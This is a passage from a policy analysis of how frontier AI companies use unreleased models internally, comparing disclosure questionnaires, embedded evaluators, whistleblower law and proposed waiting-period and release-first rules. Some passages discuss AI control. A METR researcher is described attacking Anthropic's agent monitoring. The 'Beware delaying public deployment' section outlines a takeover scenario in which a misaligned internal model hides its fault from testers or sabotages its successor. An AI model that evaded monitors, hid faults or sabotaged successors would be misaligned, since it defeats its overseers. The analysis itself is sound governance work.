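The design also deals with the problem of fixed checkpoints. It covers a system if it is riskier than anything the developer has released, because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes bad behaviour harder to rule out. If the new system or a serious incident undermines the previous argument, the developer has 14 days to send an update. The developer still reports quarterly in case there are many small changes.

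Maheshwari and colleagues want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain why any expected evidence is missing. Explaining the missing evidence would be especially useful, because silence about executives' access could otherwise mean either that there is nothing to report or that the company prefers not to discuss it.

The questions below draw on both proposals, with additions about executives.

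| Question | Objection to answering | An answer that would still help |
|---|---|---|
| Is any model in internal use ahead of your best public one, and since when? | It tells rivals about a training run before release | Tell the regulator at once and the public after a delay |
| How many people can use it, and are executives among them? | It helps a thief or spy choose a target | Publish a rough number; give roles to the regulator |
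| Who can use a version without refusals, who approves it, and when does access end? | It gives a malicious insider a map of the controls | Describe the rule in public and the details in confidence |
| What share of internal computing goes to unreleased models, and what share to capabilities research? | It reveals strategy and may speed up a race | Publish rounded shares; let an evaluator check the figures |
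| How long do AI agents work without human direction, and what share of changes to training code does an expert review? | It reveals how the company works and may look bad | Publish ranges |
| Does someone who doesn't report to the executives review their use of the model? | If the answer is no, it advertises a weakness | Publish yes or no, with a date for fixing a no |
| Has anyone outside tried to defeat your monitoring, and what did they find? | It exposes flaws that the company hasn't fixed | Publish the findings after the repair |

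The trade-secret objection is strongest for the question about computing. Rivals could infer from a sudden shift towards internal use that a company had found something worth scaling up, and might respond by racing harder. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting rounded or normalised figures, or giving the details to an outside party under a confidentiality agreement.

Security is the better reason for secrecy about insiders. Maheshwari and colleagues would put all reporting on insider threats in a separate confidential annex, since details of vetting and monitoring could help someone evade them. They also note that a misbehaving AI system might read whatever the company publishes. But if the whole annex stays secret, the public learns nothing about the part of the report most relevant to exclusive control. The public version could include the number of people with access, which is much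 less sensitive than the methods for catching those who misuse it.

Charnock and colleagues concede that any form of disclosure risks embarrassing a company, since a regulator may dislike what it reads. They argue that companies benefit anyway, because they can fix a bad practice before it causes an accident. That is probably true of careless practices, but a company deliberately keeping its best model for a few leaders wouldn't see disclosure as a benefit. Companies with the least to hide will therefore give the most complete voluntary answers.

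### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can check a company's answers instead of just collecting them. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A written questionnaire wouldn't have found them, because Anthropic couldn't report weaknesses it didn't know about.

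In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI firm owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI plans to let outside groups test models during training. Under both plans, evaluators would already have access, so they wouldn't have to wait for a release or the end of a quarter.

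The dispute has been over what evaluators can publish. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without Anthropic editing them, and OpenAI said much the same a few days later. But on October 13 Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as recently as October 5, if not later. The companies feared that evaluators might expose trade secrets or take them to a rival. Proposals under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and barring anyone from evaluating two companies at once.

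Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't describe all its work with evaluators. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. One of the sources said that by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts were large.

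Both companies' fears are reasonable up to a point, since an embedded evaluator may see a training method that would be very valuable to a competitor. But a right to approve the whole report protects much more than the method. Stan mentions a contract, seen by Reuters, which states that companies already using it let evaluators publish even confidential details without consent. If so, at least some developers have found they can accept much less control.

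Banning assessors from working at two companies would reduce leaks, but it would also leave fewer people able to say whether one company's practices were unusual. METR could compare the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because it had access to all four. A ban on moving between companies for a few months after an assessment might protect most of the secrets while leaving more people able to make such comparisons.

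Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argues that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, so an investigator has to form hypotheses and look for evidence, as a scientist would. Publishing that evidence lets outside scientists reach their own conclusions. It also helps companies learn from each other, which legal and social barriers make hard to do privately.

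Her third reason is that if evaluators published only a verdict, nobody could tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one, and companies could choose the friendly firms. This matters more because companies choose their evaluators and often pay them, as Anthropic is paying Faculty.

Cotra accepts that redactions and limited time make perfect openness impossible, and METR's Anthropic assessment shows how much a company can remove. Even so, an embedded evaluator can report things that outsiders could not otherwise learn, such as whether the executives' logs exist. The evaluator can state such a finding in one sentence without revealing any training method, so if a company redacted it, the usual defence about trade secrets would be hard to believe.

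### What staff can reveal

Evaluators see what a company agrees to show them. An employee might also notice that a director has started using a model that isn't on the internal list, or that someone has switched off a log, but the employee has far more to lose than an evaluator does.

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

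The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies said. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while raising a genuine concern. Either way, other employees who aren't sure which conversations with evaluators are allowed will probably have fewer of them, and the evaluators will learn less.

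SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. They must not share a disclosure with any officer or director accused in it.

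If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps the employee, because the company holds most of the records. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues.

The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably excludes most of the engineers who use a new model every day. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The law doesn't list evaluators or journalists among the people an employee can safely talk to, so it might not protect a safety researcher who told METR more than the company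 allowed. Kwon and Casper note that New York's law has no equivalent protection.

Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, a right that SB 53 preserves. The wording of a company's safety framework therefore matters. A chief executive's unlogged use of an unreleased model might break no law and pose no danger that SB 53 recognises. But if the published framework says that the company logs everyone's use, including the chief executive's, switching off the log breaks the framework and so violates SB 53. An engineer who noticed would have something specific and legally protected to report, whereas under a vaguer framework they would have only a suspicion.

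## Choosing rules that bind the developer too

An engineer or evaluator who finds a chief executive misusing an unreleased model needs a rule to point to. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a law that would limit what every frontier company can do with its own new models, and announced a shorter limit for Anthropic alone. Patel and Brinton would tie internal use to public release, and Forethought would give the strongest models to several institutions at once. These proposals would remove very different amounts of the developer's lead over outside users.

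### Amodei's law and Anthropic's own limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a US law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

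The speed limit most directly affects the internal lead. Amodei points out that companies have used AI to improve AI for years, for example by having models write code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human intervention or understanding. To draw a line between these, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

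Other parts of the proposal also apply inside the company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes passages that would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. The proposal would also let the government block internal training and use, as well as releases. Existing law covers some internal use, and Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt from the EU's AI Act.

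Anthropic has begun restricting its own work without waiting for Congress to act. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes three measures. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for capabilities research. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. It has also moved pretraining of its next generation of models from November to January, and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

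| Measure | Whom it binds | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed legal waiting period | Insiders, for capabilities research only | 60 to 90 days, or longer if an agency decides |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Insiders, for capabilities research only | 14 days, which Anthropic may extend |
| Pause on general release | Outsiders only | Until the misuse filters improve |
| Later pretraining | Insiders, who get the next model later; outsiders too, indirectly | At least six weeks |
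| Later internal deployment of one model | Insiders | Not stated |

On day 15, Anthropic's staff can start using a new model to build its successor, while the public may still have no release date. If the filters take four months, staff get about three and a half months of research with a model outsiders can't buy. Fear of misuse is a good explanation for the delay, as it was for Mythos Preview, but the delay still widens Anthropic's lead.

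The 14-day wait also has gaps. Read literally, it starts only "after training", so staff could use a snapshot for research while training continues. Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier. The wait covers only capabilities research, so an executive could use the new model for anything else from its first day. The legal version would have that last gap too. Constantin notes that a few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. At that threshold, its policy recommends controls on insiders up to the chief executive, which a waiting period doesn't replace.

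On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how smart superintelligence can get, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. A cap on a model's intelligence would bind insiders as much as customers, but it is much vaguer than a limit set in days.

### Is 14 days too short?

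The Straits Times observes that Anthropic's wait is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends, and sees this as a sign of investor pressure on AI companies. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November. Amodei answers that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation, and that the wait may get longer.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) criticizes the policy in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations of Claude away from an AI it can no longer stop. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, so the policy would delay catastrophe by less than three months. He considers this estimate generous because six generations may be too many and progress may continue during the waits. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.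 In his view, a company that may be about to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so.

Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has modelled these delays.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
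| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These medians are very uncertain. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland admits is generous. A law that covered only "significantly greater" capabilities might miss a company that improved its model in many small steps.

The modelled delays from a 14-day wait are much shorter than Häggström's 84 days. The endpoints differ, but the delays are probably also shorter partly because researchers keep working with older models during a wait, whereas Häggström treats the wait as a complete stop.

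Lifland's model also suggests that the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial", but he is judging it against a race in which US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, because six weeks might set Anthropic back considerably against OpenAI while hardly changing when the industry reaches dangerous capabilities.

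Lifland would like a longer wait but thinks 14 days is worth having, partly as practice. Two weeks of ordinary, monitored work would also allow much more time to catch the kind of behaviour that the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed. But the wait only helps with this if a bad result can extend it. Anthropic could make the 14 days a real test by saying in advance which results would keep a model out of research on day 15.

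### Making release the condition

Brinton proposes the simplest rule, under which AI companies could use only publicly released models for internal research and development. He concedes that this wouldn't slow AI enough by itself, but he likes that it is clear and would let the companies keep their revenue and the US keep its lead over China.

Patel accepts Amodei's waiting period but adds that the public must have access to the model during it. No model could help build its successor until it had been in public use for at least 90 days. He hopes this would expose alignment problems while there was time to fix them, alert governments and the public to what was coming, reduce racing, and prevent an extreme concentration of power in the leading company.

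The AI Futures Project had reached a similar position by June. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes an AI takeover in two stages. First a company uses an AI internally to build a better one, then it releases the better one, which takes over if it has the ability and the goals to do so. Safety tests before release focus on the second stage, but the AI's goals come from the first. If the internal model was misaligned, or secretly served a few people, its successor probably has the same fault and may be capable enough to hide it from the testers. Delaying public release would then come too late to prevent the fault.

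In a footnote, the essay says that the best policy, at least for models close to automating AI research, would be to release them before using them for that research. It acknowledges that companies learn about a model's alignment by using it internally, but says it would be better to learn this where less is at stake. It adds that delaying release could be a useful step towards delaying internal use. Anthropic's November measures are a modest example, since the company slowed release, internal deployment and pretraining at about the same time. Only the release pause, however, has no minimum or maximum length.

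AdamYedidia was largely persuaded by Patel's essay but doubts that 90 days of public use without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe for research. The doubt seems justified. Millions of users would give a model far more varied work than any test, so they might well discover that it takes reckless shortcuts. But hardly any of them would let it work on a frontier model's training code, so a tendency to sabotage its successor might never show up.

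### Sharing with several institutions

Forethought is more concerned about exclusive control than about the pace of research. It recommends that developers share their strongest capabilities with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has sole access to them. Governments could require this through legislation or as a condition of buying AI.

The word "several" matters because Forethought worries about heads of state as well as executives. A company that shared its best model only with the president's office would replace one dangerous concentration of power with another. Forethought therefore also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to avoid merging AI development into one central project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

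The recipients might include a legislature's research service, a court system's technical staff, a national laboratory, universities and an evaluator such as METR. They would need enough computing power to use the model seriously. If an executive were using thousands of copies to find weaknesses in a country's election law, one account with a daily message limit would not help the legislature much.

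Institutional access would do less for other goals. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that releasing a model to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, probably misses most of the benefits of a public release. Society as a whole wouldn't see what the model could do, and most defenders still wouldn't have access to it. But giving access to a few capable institutions with different interests may be enough to stop one company from having sole access to a decisive capability.

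### One model under each rule

Suppose a company finishes training a model on February 1, 2027, and lets its staff use it that day. If its filters are ready 60 days later, it releases the model on April 2. If they take 120 days, it releases the model on June 1. The table gives the insiders' head start, the number of days they can use the model for capabilities research before the public has any access to it.

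| Rule | Research can start | Head start, release on April 2 | Head start, release on June 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | February 1 | 60 days | 120 days |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | February 15 | 46 days | 106 days |
| Legal wait of 60 days | April 2 | None | 60 days |
| Legal wait of 90 days | May 2 | None; the public has it 30 days earlier | 30 days |
| Brinton's rule | On release | None | None |
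| Patel's amendment | 90 days after release | None; the public has it 90 days earlier | None; the public has it 90 days earlier |
| Forethought's sharing, from February 1 | February 1 | 60 days over the public, none over the institutions | 120 days over the public, none over the institutions |

The AI Futures Project's preferred order, release before research, gives the same result as Brinton's rule.

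With only a waiting period, the insiders' head start grows by a day for every day the company delays release after the wait ends, as the last column shows. Under Brinton's or Patel's rule, a company that delays release also delays its own research, so hoarding a model is no longer profitable in the way Patel fears.

The table covers research only. Staff could still use the model for everything else from February 1, so the ordinary internal lead over the public would be 60 or 120 days under all of these rules. At Anthropic's recent pace, that is about 5 or 10 AECI points. To close this gap as well, the company would have to keep the model from all staff except those testing it until the public got it. That would also meet the AI Futures Project's main condition for delaying a release, that internal use must wait too.

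The earlier calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each rule would slow the developer's research. In that calculation, AI contributed about 11 of Anthropic's 29 points a year, and its contribution had grown steadily over twelve months. Using models 14 days older would reduce progress by about 0.4 points a year. A 60-day wait, or Brinton's rule with an April release, would reduce it by about 1.8 points, and a 90-day wait by about 2.7. Patel's amendment would keep the model out of research for 150 days in total and reduce progress by about 4.5 points, which still leaves the company improving its models much faster than it did before October 2025. With a June release, the delay would be 210 days and the reduction about 6.3 points.

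These burdens would increase sharply if models came to do most of the research themselves, but the danger that the rules address would also be greater by then.

### Catching a breach

| Rule | How a breach might come to light | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic's logs, an embedded evaluator or a member of staff | Slightly slower research, borne by Anthropic alone |
| Legal waiting period | Logs that an agency can demand, evaluators or staff | Slower research everywhere; a skilled agency |
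| Pause on general release | Anyone can see a release | Lost sales, fewer defenders with the model, a larger internal lead |
| Brinton's rule | A comparison of the models on research systems with those on sale | Slower research; pressure to release early |
| Patel's amendment | The same comparison, plus the release date | Much slower research; pressure to release early |
| Forethought's sharing | Recipients notice if access stops, but not if the company hides a better model | More places for misuse or leaks |

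Amodei would require companies to admit embedded evaluators, who could verify that safeguards work as described. This is the most useful part of his proposal for enforcing the rest, because everyone can check the limit on outsiders, but checking the other limits depends on someone inside the company.

Brinton's rule would be the easiest for an evaluator to check, because the evaluator needs only a list of the models running on the company's research systems and a list of the models on sale. To check a waiting period, the evaluator also has to know when training ended, which a company can dispute because it may keep adjusting a model for months. Patel's rule avoids that dispute by counting from a public date.

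Lawsuits could add a penalty when a breach causes harm. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for carelessness even if they have obeyed the new law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, and also agrees that liability isn't enough on its own. *Beware delaying public deployment* raises a more specific concern, that liability might make companies more reluctant to release models without affecting their internal use, which seldom harms anyone directly. Liability would then widen the lead. The essay raises the same concern about the duties that the EU, California and New York attach to public release.

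### Would the rules force dangerous models onto the market?

Neither Patel nor Brinton would order a company to release anything. A company could withhold a dangerous model for as long as it liked, provided it didn't use the model for research.

But if a company can't start on its next model until the current one is public, its researchers will want the filters finished quickly, and the people who decide whether the filters are good enough work for the same chief executive. A cautious release already costs Anthropic sales, and under Patel's amendment it would also delay its research. Outsiders would therefore need to approve the safeguards. Amodei's licensed testers, together with a government power to block releases, could do this.

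The danger also depends on the subject. *Beware delaying public deployment* says that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that a model can refuse to help with them without hindering many defenders. A public release can therefore filter out weapons biology with little harm. In cybersecurity, the same request may come from an attacker or a defender, so filters do more harm. The essay described catastrophic misuse of models at Mythos's level as quite unlikely in June, but predicted real trade-offs later.

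It also describes a strategy that would make the gap an advantage. If companies never sold frontier capabilities to the public, defenders with privileged access might always stay ahead of attackers. Companies would need great discipline and would give up a lot of revenue. The strategy could also backfire if the public models later improved in one large jump that society wasn't ready for.

Some models may never be fit for release. Patel would keep these out of research too, which seems too strict when the company's only concern is how customers might use the model. For such a model, a law could allow research to begin once the agency had examined the evidence and several institutions had used the model for 90 days. Keeping a model from the public would then delay the company's research with it, but the company would not have to choose between releasing an unsafe model and never using it for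 research.

### Releasing a weaker version

A company could technically comply with Brinton's rule by selling a poor copy of its best model under the same name. The law would therefore have to require the public version to have the same weights as the one used for research. An evaluator could check this by comparing digital fingerprints of the two weights files, which would differ if even one number did.

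Identical weights aren't enough, though, because filters, prices and usage limits also determine what customers get. A company might charge so much that only a handful of people used the model, and 90 days of such limited use would reveal very little. Requiring a minimum volume of outside use would prevent this. The company could also list the subjects its filters cover and let evaluators measure how often the filters are triggered by anything else.

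Updates are harder to handle because companies retrain their models all the time. If every small change restarted the clock, nobody could ever use a current model for research, but if no change did, a company could release an early version and then improve the internal one for a year. A sensible rule might restart the clock once the internal version beat the public one by a set margin on agreed tests, perhaps 2 AECI points, though today's measurements are barely precise enough for that.

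Patel himself would allow the public version one large weakness, a refusal to do frontier AI research, so that adversaries can't use it to speed up their own work while American companies wait. The public would still see the model and use it for other work first, which is valuable, but only the developer could use it for capabilities research, which lets a lead build on itself. University researchers and smaller companies would therefore be no better placed to catch up than they are now.

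### What counts as using a model for research?

Amodei's examples show how hard this line is to draw. If a model speeds up a mathematical operation on the company's chips, both the next training run and customers benefit. When Claude found out why a software upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, it was both doing maintenance and helping to train new models. Safety research can also make models more capable.

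A rule about access would be easier to enforce than one about purpose, which invites arguments over every such case. During the wait, the company would keep the new model off the systems that hold its training code and run its experiments, and any exception would appear in the logs. A researcher could still describe a problem to the model in a chat window and type in the answer by hand. But that is much slower than having thousands of agents work through the night, and Amodei is trying to slow down the agents.

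Brinton's wording is broader, since "internal R&D" could include safety research. That makes the rule harder to evade, but safety teams would have to study a new model's faults without its help or get an exemption that other teams would be tempted to claim too.

Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies put into AI research. A cap would still need a definition of research, but counting chips is easier than determining what they are used for, and the cap would apply whichever model did the work. It would slow development but wouldn't address who had the best model, so someone mainly worried about exclusive control would also want a rule requiring release or sharing.

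### Rivals who are not bound

An American law wouldn't apply to a laboratory in China. On the rough figures above, a US developer would lose about five weeks of progress a year relative to a foreign rival with no such rule if it had to wait 90 days, and about eight weeks under Patel's amendment. Public release would put the developer at a further disadvantage, because rivals could train imitations on the model's answers.

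Amodei thinks the US can take reasonable precautions and stay ahead of China while it maintains its export controls on chips and seeks to coordinate with China on safety. Mowshowitz agrees, and supports three bills meant to tighten the controls. Brinton also expects the US to stay ahead under his rule, though he doesn't estimate how much of its lead it would lose.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much slowing down is necessary. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

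The same problem exists on a smaller scale among American companies. Only Anthropic is slowed by its 14-day wait, and it could lose ground to OpenAI and Google if it adopted the full 90 days alone. But by the rough estimate, going from 14 days to 90 would set it back a little over 2 AECI points a year, or about four weeks of progress. That loss matters when the leading companies are only months apart, though it is smaller than the six weeks of pretraining Anthropic has already given up.
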